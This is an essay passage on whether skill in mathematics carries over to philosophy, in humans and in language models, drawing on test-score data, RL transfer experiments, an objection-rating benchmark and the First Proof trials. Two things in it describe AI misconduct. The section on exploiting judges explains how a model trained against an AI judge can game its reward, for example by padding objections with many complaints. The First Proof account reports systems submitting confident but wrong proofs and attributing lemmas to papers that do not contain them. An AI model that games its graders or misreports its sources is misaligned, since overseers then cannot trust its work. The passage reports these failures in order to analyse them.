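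Putnam helped solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method of deciding whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. He and Martin Davis found most of a proof that no such method exists for a wider class of equations, in which unknowns can appear as exponents. Their proof relied on a then-unproved claim about prime numbers, and Julia Robinson showed how to do without it. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich extended the result to ordinary polynomial equations.

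In the 1960s Putnam proposed that a mental state such as pain is like a state of a Turing machine. Such a state is defined by what it leads to rather than by what the machine is made of, so an octopus could feel pain even though its brain is very different from ours. This view, called functionalism, uses a concept from mathematics but no difficult theorem. His most famous thought experiment, which uses no mathematical concepts, describes a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes, which its inhabitants call "water", isn't H₂O. Putnam concluded that what a word means depends partly on the speaker's surroundings.

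Putnam later rejected functionalism, and philosophers still disagree about whether he was right to do so. He never had to withdraw his work on Hilbert's problem. The same abilities brought him lasting agreement with his colleagues in mathematics but not in philosophy. Leibniz had a similar experience. He and Isaac Newton discovered calculus independently and their methods gave the same answers, but Leibniz and Newton's ally Samuel Clarke argued until Leibniz's death about whether space exists apart from the things in it.

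### Who is missing from the list

A list of people who succeeded at both subjects doesn't show how many were good at only one. David Hume, Friedrich Nietzsche and Elizabeth Anscombe are major philosophers who did no important mathematics. Thomas Hobbes, one of the most influential political philosophers, did mathematics badly. In 1655 he claimed to have constructed a square with exactly the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass, which is impossible. The mathematician John Wallis pointed out his mistakes, and Hobbes defended himself for more than twenty years. Leonhard Euler was one of the greatest mathematicians, but few philosophers now read his defence of the Bible against freethinkers.

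The list is also weighted towards the parts of philosophy closest to mathematics. Frege and Russell are famous largely for logic, the theory of meaning and the philosophy of mathematics, where mathematical skill very likely helps. A list of great moral philosophers would contain far fewer mathematicians.

Still, the nine names are some evidence. Suppose there have been 200 major philosophers, so these nine make up 4.5%. If only one in a thousand similarly educated people did serious mathematics, major philosophers would have been 45 times as likely as their peers to do it. Part of this excess would come from opportunity, because in the seventeenth century nobody had to choose between a mathematics department and a philosophy department, and a man with Descartes's leisure could try both. To separate talent from opportunity, we need data on people who weren't selected for their success.

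### Test scores

Many applicants to American graduate schools take the GRE, which has verbal and quantitative sections scored from 130 to 170 and a writing section scored from 0 to 6. ETS's *GRE Subject Test Interpretative Data* breaks down scores from July 2021 to June 2024 by the subject people intended to study, and ETS's *GRE General Test Interpretive Data* (2025) gives the averages for all test takers.

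| Group | Verbal | Quantitative | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (about 930,000) | 151 | 158 | 3.4 |
| Philosophy (937) | 160 | 156 | 4.3 |
| Mathematical sciences (about 14,300) | 154 | 165 | 3.6 |

Out of about fifty fields, future philosophers had the highest verbal average and future mathematicians the highest quantitative average. Across all test-takers, the correlation between the two scores was 0.45, where 0 would mean no tendency to rise together and 1 a perfect one. If the scores follow bell curves, someone in the top tenth on the quantitative section has about a 29% chance of being in the top tenth on the verbal section, compared with 10% if the scores were unrelated. People who excel at one are therefore more likely to excel at the other, though most do not.

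We can use the correlation of 0.45 to predict each group's average score on its weaker section. Future mathematicians are 0.75 standard deviations above average on the quantitative section, so they should be about 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.34 standard deviations above average on the verbal section. That is a score of 154, which matches their actual score. Future philosophers are 1.06 standard deviations above average on the verbal section, so they should score about 162 on the quantitative section, but they scored only 156. Apparently, many people who are good with both words and numbers apply to study something other than philosophy.

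This is better evidence about who chooses philosophy than about what philosophy requires. About one in five future philosophers scored at least 165, the average for future mathematicians, on the quantitative section. Because many more people apply to study mathematics, roughly 1,460 future mathematicians scored at least 165 on the verbal section, compared with about 275 future philosophers.

The writing section is probably the closest of the three to philosophy, because test-takers have to develop and defend a position. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.04 with quantitative scores. Some of the strongest test-takers in mathematics were probably writing in a second language, which would hide a real connection. The quantitative section is also a poor measure of what mathematicians do, since it includes no proofs and 23% of future mathematicians got the highest possible score.

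Prinzing and Vazquez (2025), in *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, used records of 649,511 American students, including 4,843 who majored in philosophy. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on the verbal part of the SAT, a college entrance test, had 57% greater odds of majoring in philosophy. For a typical student, this would raise the chance from about 7.5 to 11.7 in 1,000. Scores on the math part made no significant difference.

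Prinzing and Vazquez then compared students with similar SAT scores at the end of college. Philosophy majors ranked first out of 57 majors on the verbal section of the GRE, 30th on the quantitative section, and first on the LSAT, a law school entrance test that consists mostly of logic problems. This suggests that studying philosophy makes people better at following and criticising arguments in words, but does little for their mathematics. However, the SAT has no logic section, so the comparison doesn't rule out that students who were already good at logic were drawn to philosophy.

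The Cognitive Reflection Test seems to connect the two subjects more closely. It consists of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, such as how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5. (They take 5 minutes, not 100.) In 2010 Jonathan Livengood and colleagues reported that people who had studied philosophy did better on this test than people who hadn't. But Prinzing and Vazquez found that students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course already scored far above the general population, so studying philosophy can't explain all of the difference.

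The puzzles need only simple arithmetic and mostly measure whether people check an answer that comes to mind too easily. Mathematicians and philosophers both need that habit. It is less clear whether it leads people to particular philosophical conclusions. *Great Minds do not Think Alike* (2023) reports two studies of 1,299 people, including philosophers, in which those who did well on such tests were more likely to prefer atheism to theism. But most of the correlations between test scores and philosophical views disappeared once the analysis controlled for other factors, such as skill with numbers and a preference for open-minded thinking.

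### Children in the top 1%

People near the average might do well at both subjects because they are bright and hard-working, while at the highest levels different people might excel at each. The best evidence on this comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed over 5,000 talented people since 1971. Most of them took the SAT at about 12 or 13, years before other students, so that the test could distinguish the very able from the extraordinarily able.

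In *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences*, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2007) followed 2,409 participants from the top 1% for more than 25 years. They calculated each participant's level, which is the sum of the mathematical and verbal scores, and tilt, which is the mathematical score minus the verbal score. A child with 700 in mathematics and 500 in verbal has a level of 1,200 and a tilt of +200, while a child with those scores reversed has the same level and a tilt of −200.

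Level predicted how much people achieved, and tilt predicted which fields they achieved it in. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* summarises research finding that people with a mathematical tilt earned more science and engineering degrees and patents, while people with a verbal tilt earned more humanities degrees and published more books. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) report no threshold within the top 1% above which extra ability stopped mattering. Level is a good measure of general intelligence, so these results support the idea of a shared talent as well as distinct ones.

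Tilt is unrelated to general intelligence mostly because of arithmetic. If mathematical and verbal scores vary by the same amount, the difference between them (tilt) is uncorrelated with their sum, however closely the two scores are related.

Tilt might also reflect people's choices rather than their abilities. The Fordham Institute's *Who Rises to the Top* reports on 320 participants who each scored in the top 1 in 10,000 on at least one of the two parts. For 94% of them, even the weaker score was in the top 1%, but they still tended to choose careers that used their stronger side. A woman who becomes an engineer because she finds mathematics even easier than writing might have made an excellent philosopher. The study's humanities graduates and authors are also an imperfect substitute for philosophers, who do better on the GRE's quantitative section than humanities students in general (156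 against 153).

The human data suggest that mathematics and philosophy draw on a substantial shared ability, and that a smaller set of separate abilities influences what people do with it. If we know only that someone is a brilliant mathematician, we should think her much more likely than average to be capable of good philosophy, but we still shouldn't expect her to be. Based on the correlation above, even someone with a perfect quantitative score of 170 should get only about 156 on the verbal section, four points below the average future philosopher.

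### From people to models

The same inference is riskier for AI. Someone who can multiply two eight-digit numbers in her head is probably clever in other ways, because skill at mental arithmetic and other skills have common causes in people, such as a good memory and good schooling. A pocket calculator can multiply the same numbers, but its skill doesn't come from those causes, and it lacks the other skills.

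Language models are much less specialised than calculators, but human norms can mislead us about them too. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 169 on the GRE's verbal section and 163 on its quantitative section. A person with those scores would be a very promising applicant in philosophy, but GPT-4 was not, and Bentham's Bulldog judged later models to be worse at philosophy than PhD students. The verbal section tests vocabulary and reading because, in people, these indicate abilities that are harder to test. A model trained on most of the internet can do well on it without having those abilities to the same degree.

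A correlation between two abilities doesn't show that training one will improve the other, even in humans. Philosophy majors in Prinzing and Vazquez's data finished 0.48 standard deviations ahead of other students on the verbal section. If that advantage had carried over in line with the correlation of 0.45, they would have been about 0.22 ahead on the quantitative section, but Prinzing and Vazquez found no significant difference there. The correlation describes differences among people who started with different brains and childhoods, whereas rewarding a model for correct proofs is more like teaching a student.

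So it matters how the model became good at mathematics. If a developer improves it by making it larger and training it on more text of every kind, its philosophy will probably improve as well. If the developer mainly adds millions of problems that a program can mark, the improvement may be more limited to mathematics. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, but their developers usually made both kinds of change at once.

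The mathematician-philosophers on the list also differ from a model in how they came to understand ordinary life. When Whitehead turned to philosophy in his sixties, he had brought up children, argued with friends and lost a son in the First World War. People who couldn't do algebra knew most of what he knew about responsibility, grief and promises. We can usually assume that a great mathematician has this ordinary understanding as well as mathematical talent. A model has to get both from its training. It may have learned a great deal about ordinary life from what people have written, but its theorems aren't evidence that it has.

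## Experiments on whether mathematical training carries over

The most direct evidence comes from transfer experiments, in which researchers train a model only on mathematics and compare its scores on other tests before and after. The models in these experiments are far smaller than those behind the famous results of 2026. Most of the tests also have answer keys, so the results are better evidence about transfer to science or programming than about transfer to philosophy.

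### Practice and imitation

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, first tested more than 20 publicly available models that were good at mathematics. For most of them, the gains in mathematics had not carried over to other subjects. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better outside mathematics than those trained to imitate worked solutions, but the models also differed in many other ways.

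To test whether the training method was responsible, the researchers trained copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base model on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to reproduce correct solutions written by a larger model. Another wrote its own solutions and got a reward whenever its final answer was right.

The average score on four mathematics tests rose from 27.7% to 49.8% for the copy trained by imitation and to 53.8% for the copy trained by reinforcement learning. On four tests of science, programming, planning and medicine, the average rose from 30.2% to 45.3% with imitation and to 51.0% with reinforcement learning. (The paper prints 60.0% for the last figure, but its four scores average 51.0%.) The copies differed most on tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions about a conversation. On these tests, the average rose from 45.7% to 53.2%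 with reinforcement learning and fell to 21.1% with imitation.

In reinforcement learning, a model practises on its own attempts, so it changes less and forgets less than a model that imitates somebody else's. Huan and colleagues confirmed that reinforcement learning altered the model's choice of words much less than imitation did. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserves a more balanced mix of skills, although gains outside mathematics are limited.

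In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reused the mathematics problems from this experiment to train the same Qwen model and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. The table gives percentage scores before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The 2025 column comes from the original experiment and the 2026 columns from the new one.

| Test | Qwen, 2025 | Qwen, 2026 | Gemma, 2026 |
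|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

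The large improvement in planning in the 2025 column is probably mostly an artefact. The same untrained model scored 10.7% in one laboratory and 54.3% in the other, so its score must have depended heavily on how the researchers ran the test. A model that has only learned to predict text often fails to give its answer in the form a test requires, and any training that fixes this will raise its score even if its reasoning hasn't improved.

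Qwen's gains in science and programming are more believable because they appeared in both experiments. They were smaller in 2026, when the model also improved less at mathematics. The earlier experiment found small gains in following instructions and spotting invented facts, but the 2026 experiment found losses in both.

Gemma got slightly worse at science and planning. Cheng, Huang and colleagues conclude that a model's success in the subject it trains on doesn't reliably predict how its performance in others will change. That seems right as advice to developers. But Gemma gained at most a few points on any mathematics test, so it had little new mathematical skill to carry over, and its results are weak evidence that such skill doesn't transfer to other subjects.

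In the 2026 experiment, the Qwen model scored higher in science after training to imitate solutions (56.1%) than after reinforcement learning (47.3%). But with imitation, its score for following instructions fell from 66.2% to 22.0%.

### Strategies that training favours

Cheng, Huang and colleagues think that reinforcement learning mainly changes which strategies a model prefers. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen both before and after training and sorted them by strategy. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was missing from the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question, although the untrained model might have used it if given more attempts.

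They also built a mathematical model of this process. In an idealised limit, training eliminates every strategy except those that the training problems support most, and the survivors keep their original proportions. Suppose that, when a model faces a certain philosophical question, it

- derives consequences from definitions 20% of the time,
- works backwards from the conclusion 30% of the time, and
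- questions a premise 50% of the time.

A hypothetical model derives consequences 20% of the time, works backwards 30% of the time, and questions a premise 50% of the time. If mathematical training supports the first two approaches equally and the third not at all, the trained model will derive consequences 20 ÷ (20 + 30) = 40% of the time, work backwards 60% of the time, and never question a premise. Its success rate will double from 20% to 40% on questions that only a derivation can answer, but fall from 50% to zero on questions that require it to reject a premise.

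These percentages are invented and real training doesn't go this far, but the example shows how the same training could make a model better at checking inferences and worse at judging premises. Most mathematics problems come with premises the solver is supposed to accept.

Training can also affect how many problems a model solves given many attempts. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Qwen's success rate on a single attempt rose from 15.7% to 33.5% after training, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 90% to 83% (27 problems to 25). On a puzzle called BoxNet, which the untrained model almost never solved, the single-attempt rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share solved at least once rose from 34% to 51%. So mathematical training can make a model's rarer ideas either more or less common. Philosophers need unusual arguments as well as reliable ones,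 so it would matter to them which way this effect goes.

### Which subjects gain

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a Qwen model, in two sizes, on 3,000 problems from one of six subjects, then tested each copy on all six. Scores in mathematics, programming and science rose even when the training problems came from another subject. Scores on logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and reading tables rose little unless the model had been trained on the same subject.

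The researchers suspect that the first group of subjects gained more because the models had already been trained on a lot of text about them, and that practice on one subject brought out knowledge of another. Models are also trained on a lot of philosophy, so this explanation suggests that mathematical training might bring out philosophical ability. But that text includes plenty of bad philosophy, and a reward for correct mathematical answers doesn't specify which philosophical habits to bring out.

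Of the tasks tested, the logic puzzles are closest to checking inferences, which is part of a philosopher's work. In a zebra puzzle, for example, the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house. The larger version of Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained mostly on mathematics, solved 47.5% of the AIME problems but scored only 0.5% on zebra puzzles. A model of the same size trained on all six subjects scored 45.2% on the zebra puzzles. The scoring gave partial credit, so the mathematics model's near-zero score may mean that it formatted its answers incorrectly, rather than that it couldn't do the reasoning.

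Training on harder mathematics can make a model worse at other tasks. When the researchers replaced a mixture of easy and hard mathematics problems with mostly hard ones, scores rose by 2.8 to 6.3 points on all three mathematics tests, but the score on HumanEval, a test of fairly easy programming, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. AI companies have strong incentives to train on very hard mathematics, and this result is a reason not to assume that doing so improves everything else. Training on all six subjects at once worked about as well in each subject as specialising in it, so a developer can avoid most of the problem by mixing in other subjects.

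Two studies from 2026 have conflicting results. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* compares four subjects by calculating a trained model's guaranteed minimum accuracy. Mathematics was the best subject to train on, raising that minimum for every other subject, by as much as 25.9 points for general reasoning.

In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models that practised mathematics using fixed reference material scored lower than the untrained model on a test of searching for information. A model that learned to find and use the material itself scored 1.7 points higher than the untrained model on that test, and 2.3 points higher on a test of learning from a supplied text. The habit of looking things up, which this model had practised, seems to have carried over, rather than mathematical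 reasoning in general.

### A test closer to philosophy

The dataset that contains the argument about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is much closer to philosophy than any of these tests. Cooper and colleagues collected 951 objections to 442 short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, the philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. About half of the objections came from people and the rest from models. Experts rated each objection from 0 to 1.

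The two most important ratings are for centrality and strength. Centrality measures how much damage an objection would do if it succeeded. Suppose the argument in a text is that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true and Z follows from either, so Z is 75% likely. Refuting X would cut the probability of Z by a third, to 50%, so an objection to X has a centrality of about 1/3. Strength measures how fully the objection refutes what it attacks. The raters multiplied the two to get the total damage, which was their starting point for an overall score. They also considered whether the objection was correct, clear and free of padding. An appeal to authority, such as "most philosophers reject this", received no credit for strength.

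One text argues that a lack of money doesn't make anyone less free, because only active interference by other people can do that. One objection compares a person born without legs with a person whose government removed her legs at birth. Neither can walk, and the second might not know she ever had legs, so it seems odd to count only the second as unfree to walk. Four raters agreed that the objection attacks the heart of the argument, but they rated its strength at 0.30, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.83. Someone who would naturally say that the first person lacks an ability, not a freedom, will find the objection weak.

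Emery Cooper rated nearly all the objections, and the researchers tested whether a model's ratings put pairs of objections to the same text in the same order as hers. A model that reverses a pair is penalised by the difference between Cooper's two scores. The penalty is 1 if she gave 1 and 0, but only 0.02 if she gave 0.45 and 0.43. If the model rates both objections equally, the penalty is half the difference.

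GPT-5 had the lowest average penalty, at 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. Guessing gets half of the pairs wrong, so getting all of them wrong would give a penalty of about 0.346. GPT-5 usually recognised the better objection when the difference was large, but it still incurred about 23% of the maximum penalty.

One weakness of the test is that a model could do fairly well by recognising who wrote each objection, because the objections written by models were mostly bad and the long ones written by the researchers were nearly always good. However, almost half of the objections came from people, and a model that relied only on authorship would have trouble with texts where one kind of author had written all the objections.

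### How far the experts agreed

A model can't be expected to match one expert more closely than other experts do. To measure how closely experts agree, four people rated the same 52 objections without seeing one another's scores, and two more rated some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their disagreements. The researchers had told them to change a rating only in response to a point about the argument itself, not because others disagreed.

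On a measure that combines all the ratings, each expert's scores differed from the group's final average by 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and by 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5, the best model, differed from that average by 0.169, more than any expert did even before the discussion.

The raters may have moved together partly out of politeness, despite their instructions. But some of the improvement occurred without social pressure. When Cooper rechecked her own ratings before the discussion, their distance from the eventual average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. Many disagreements came from misreading a text or overlooking a possible interpretation, mistakes that people can correct by rereading.

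Only three large disagreements remained. One, about the two people without legs, depended on how compelling the raters found the comparison. On another objection, raters who held opposite views about its conclusion still agreed closely about its strength. This supports the idea that people can agree more easily about the strength of an argument than about its conclusion. However, the raters were a small group who shared many interests, and the researchers acknowledge that a different group might have disagreed more. Raters from different philosophical traditions, such as a Kantian, a Thomist and a follower of Wittgenstein, would be a harder test of this idea.

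### Whether longer reasoning helps

If training on mathematics improves models' reasoning on every subject, models should judge arguments better when they use extended reasoning, which developers train largely on mathematics and code. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models. Some pairs were a single model with extended reasoning switched on or off, and others were two sibling models, one of which was built for extended reasoning.

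Extended reasoning lowered the ranking error in six of the ten pairs, raised it in three and made no difference in one. The largest decrease was 0.015 and the largest increase was 0.014, both smaller than the margin of error on the individual scores. On average, the error fell by about 0.001. Extended reasoning makes a very large difference on difficult mathematics problems, by contrast.

The researchers suspect that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on problems with checkable answers, and that the training doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. They may be right, but the comparison doesn't isolate mathematical training. Switching off a model's extended reasoning doesn't remove what it learned from practising mathematics. The models without extended reasoning also explained their ratings step by step before giving them, so they did some reasoning too. All of the models date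 from 2025 or earlier, and none could solve the problems that made AI mathematics famous.

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 46 tasks involving arguments, such as spotting fallacies and rating an argument's quality. Telling the models to think step by step helped most of them judge quality, but it often made them worse at spotting fallacies and finding missing premises. GPT-4.1's score on that group of tasks fell from 0.556 to 0.465. Qwen3-32B failed because it often started a chain of reasoning and never finished it.

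The same study tested whether training on some argument tasks helps with others. Its best model averaged 0.639 on five tasks when trained directly on each one, but only 0.569 when trained on all the other tasks. Transfer was nearly complete for spotting personal attacks (0.890 against 0.912) and poor for judging whether two arguments are similar (0.468 against 0.636). This partial transfer between argument tasks is a reason to be cautious about expecting much transfer from mathematics. But the study trained its models by imitation, which tends to carry over less well than reinforcement learning.

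A cleaner experiment would train two copies of the same untrained model, one on mathematics and the other on an equal number of problems from a different subject, and have both rank Cooper and colleagues' objections. This needn't be expensive, because university researchers have trained small models in about three hours. The bigger obstacle is that too few objections have been rated. Each ranking score has a margin of error of about 0.02, and the gap between guessing and GPT-5 is only 0.093, so the experiment could easily miss a modest effect of mathematical training.

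### Why a correlation across models isn't transfer

Like people, models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Statisticians can summarise this with a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests.

Judging philosophical arguments seems to fit the pattern. In Cooper and colleagues' ranking, GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.1 (error 0.127), which did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.158), and the order broadly matches rankings of general ability. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model without extended reasoning, had a lower error (0.103) than o1 (0.122) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.115), which were both much better at mathematics. The margins of error overlap, so these exceptions are only weak evidence that mathematical skill didn't determine the order.

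As with people, such a correlation doesn't show that training one ability will improve another, as a study by Cheng, Hao and colleagues illustrates. They tested two versions of SimpleRL, a model trained on mathematics, and the larger version beat the smaller one on all 17 tests, from competition mathematics to reading financial tables. Mathematics scores therefore rose together with all the others, but the two versions had much the same mathematical training. The larger one did better because it was larger and had started from a stronger model.

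When the same researchers kept model size fixed and changed only the mathematics problems used in training, mathematics scores rose and one programming score fell by nine points. This is better evidence about the effect of mathematical training than the first comparison, in which increasing model size improved every ability, including mathematics.

Scores on tests that cover many subjects, such as Humanity's Last Exam, are also limited as evidence about philosophy. Every question on that exam needs a definite answer, so its philosophy questions can cover what follows from a set of premises or what a particular philosopher believed, but not whether that philosopher was right.

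### Training on judged answers

A developer who wants a model to be good at philosophy could skip mathematics and train it on philosophy, using a judge in place of an answer key. The usual judge is a reward model, which is trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. The developer can also give the judge a rubric, a list of separate criteria such as those Cooper and colleagues used, and add up the scores.

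Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, compared checked and judged training. They trained copies of a small Qwen model on 5,000 prompts each and varied only the prompts and the source of the reward. The first two columns below show mathematics results. The last two show the percentage of open-ended requests on which another model preferred the trained model's response to a standard competitor's.

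| Training | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The model trained only on conversation improved almost as much on MATH500 as the one trained on mathematics, although its reward model was never given a correct answer. The mathematics model did slightly better on the harder AIME problems. Mathematical training also improved open-ended answers considerably, but much less than training on conversation did.

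The researchers suggest that the reward model may have learned something about correctness from the human choices. The small Qwen model may also have had mathematical ability that almost any sensible training would bring out. Either way, the results are evidence that a model can learn to reason better without an answer key, which is encouraging for philosophy. The results also suggest that training on philosophical questions with a good judge would improve philosophical writing more than extra mathematics would.

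But the last two columns measure a judge's preferences. The conversation model also wrote longer answers, which judges often prefer. Yin and colleagues checked for this with a version of Arena-Hard that discounts length and formatting. The conversation model still won, by 77.0% to 62.8%, so length doesn't explain its lead. The reward model and the final judge could still share subtler preferences, such as for confident or agreeable answers, and training a model to score well with one would then raise its score with the other.

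### How a model can exploit a judge

To find weak points in their AI judges, Cooper and colleagues had models write many objections, had their best judges score them, and picked out some of the highest-scoring ones. Some of these were good, but the judges had badly overrated others.

A simple example shows why such a search finds the judge's mistakes. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 objections are good, and a judge gives top marks to 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. Then 90 good objections and 45 bad ones get top marks, so a third of the top-rated objections are bad even though the judge rarely overrates a bad one. Training then makes these overrated objections more common, especially if they are easier to write than good ones.

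A detailed rubric prevents some ways of gaming the score but creates others. Under Cooper and colleagues' rules, an objection that makes nine bad points and one devastating one counts as doing as much damage as the devastating point alone. A model rewarded only for damage could therefore list every complaint it can generate, since only one has to succeed. The rubric's separate scores for correctness and for sticking to a single issue would penalise this, but the developer has to decide how much each score should count. If correctness counts for too much, the model can score well by making true but trivial remarks.

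Without a verifier, a developer who suspects that a model is fooling its judge has to ask people to rate the answers, which is slow. Cooper and colleagues needed about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short objection. One of Yin and colleagues' small training runs required scoring about 61,000 answers, so an expert spending ten minutes on each would need about five years of full-time work.

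## Judging AI-written proofs and AI-written philosophy

A model can grade thousands of answers overnight, but only people can establish whether its grades are any good. A trial in which people judge AI's work can measure a text's resemblance to an expert's, its persuasiveness (whether readers approve of it), the quality of its argument, or the truth of its conclusion. The trials in mathematics have mostly measured argument quality and truth, while two of the best-known trials in philosophy measured resemblance and persuasiveness.

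### Marking olympiad proofs

In *Proof or Bluff?* (March 2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues tested leading models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, all of which require proofs. Experts marked the solutions within hours of the problems' release, so the models couldn't have seen the answers in training. No model scored above 30%, and most scored below 5%, although leading models already matched top human contestants in competitions that ask only for a number. A model can guess a number from a pattern without having an argument, which a marker who reads the whole solution will notice.

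These scores went out of date within four months, when models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote correct proofs for most of the problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Better proofs take longer to mark. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) collected experts' marks for 435 AI-written solutions to 145 contest problems. It describes expert marking as accurate but slow and costly. Models can also mark proofs, but their marks depend on the model, the rubric and the wording of the prompt.

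In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes faulty proofs, criticises them and rewrites them to make the faults harder to catch. They also designed a new AI marker with 14% lower error than the best earlier one. In one case, an AI marker gave full marks in all 16 attempts to a proof that people had given a mark of 1, so repeating the marking didn't correct the error.

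### First Proof in February

Olympiad problems are short and are chosen because they have neat solutions. On February 5, 2026, eleven mathematicians published a harder test called First Proof, along with encrypted solutions, and gave everyone about a week to attempt it. Each of its ten problems had come up in someone's research, and that person had solved it but not yet put the solution online. *First Proof* (2026), which explains the test's design, says that a human expert has to assess the answers for now.

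The organisers themselves also tested AI models on the problems. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that the models produced confident proofs for all ten, but only two were correct, and a nearly identical proof of one of those already existed. Because all the proofs were confident, a reader could not use confidence to tell which were correct. Someone who knew only that two of the ten were correct should have given each proof a 20% chance of being correct.

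OpenAI posted its own attempts on February 14, the day the organisers revealed their solutions. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six of the ten had a high chance of being correct. By the time Howlett's article appeared that day, mathematicians had pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* also counts five from OpenAI, leaving out problem 2. Another team, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos, claimed two solutions in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches* but described them as still "under audit".

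Finding a fault in a proof is much quicker than confirming that it has none, because a single bad step invalidates it. According to the Harvard Department of Mathematics, some of the February solutions were nearly impossible to check. In some cases, it was also hard to tell how much of the work the AI had done without guidance from mathematicians. The organisers never formally graded the submissions, so there is no official count of how many of the claimed solutions were correct.

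### How referees judge a research proof

For the second round, in June, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited 30 referees. The referees judged 39 solutions from four systems, knowing each system only by a code name (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). At least two experts in the relevant field read each solution. They could call it essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. An error was minor if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without anyone checking the correction.

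Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* puts the best system's score at six or seven.

One problem shows what the referees had to do. Suppose each of several coins has a weight and lands heads with probability p, and the weights add up to 1. For which values of p is there always a probability of at least p that the coins landing heads have a total weight of at least p?

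Anyone can check part of the answer with simple arithmetic. If there are three coins of equal weight and p is 0.4, at least two must land heads, which has a probability of 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352. This is less than 0.4, so the claim fails for that p. It may hold for every p up to 1/3, but the mathematicians who set the problem had proved this only up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

One system proved the claim for 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for a further family of values that appeared to be new. All three referees passed this proof. Another system's proof relied on a lemma to which the referees found an explicit counterexample, and anyone who accepts the counterexample must give up the lemma. The system had attributed this lemma and another important step to published papers, but neither seemed to be in them. All three referees rejected this proof.

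Many of the solutions gave the routine steps in full detail but justified the hardest step only by saying that it followed from "standard arguments" or by citing a paper that didn't contain it. This makes spot checks unreliable. If one step out of 50 is wrong, a reader who checks ten at random has an 80% chance of missing it. An experienced referee does better by going straight to the step where she would expect to get stuck.

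Correct solutions could still be bad scholarship. Three systems solved a problem about Möbius bands by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, and one followed parts of his paper line by line, down to its labels, without citing it. The referees said that a journal would probably have rejected such a paper at once. All three solutions passed anyway, because the organisers had ruled that a correct and comprehensible proof needed at most minor revisions, however poor its citations.

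### Better proofs and a penalty for wrong ones

In October, five systems attempted ten new problems. *First Proof* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, a program that calls several models many times and has them check the work, solved nine, and that GPT-6 Astra, working alone, solved seven. Each problem was solved by at least one system. The only system built on a model that anyone can download solved none. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that the other two, MerLean and Anthropic's Siege, solved four and three. A solution could count as correct despite small, easily fixed errors, so these figures are not counts of flawless proofs, as *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out.

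This time, referees could give a wrong proof a negative score, while a blank answer got zero. If we simplify the scale to +1 for a correct proof and −1 for a wrong one, a system with probability p of being right has an expected score of 2p − 1 if it submits, so it should submit only if it is more than 50% confident. Siege submitted only five proofs, three of which were correct.

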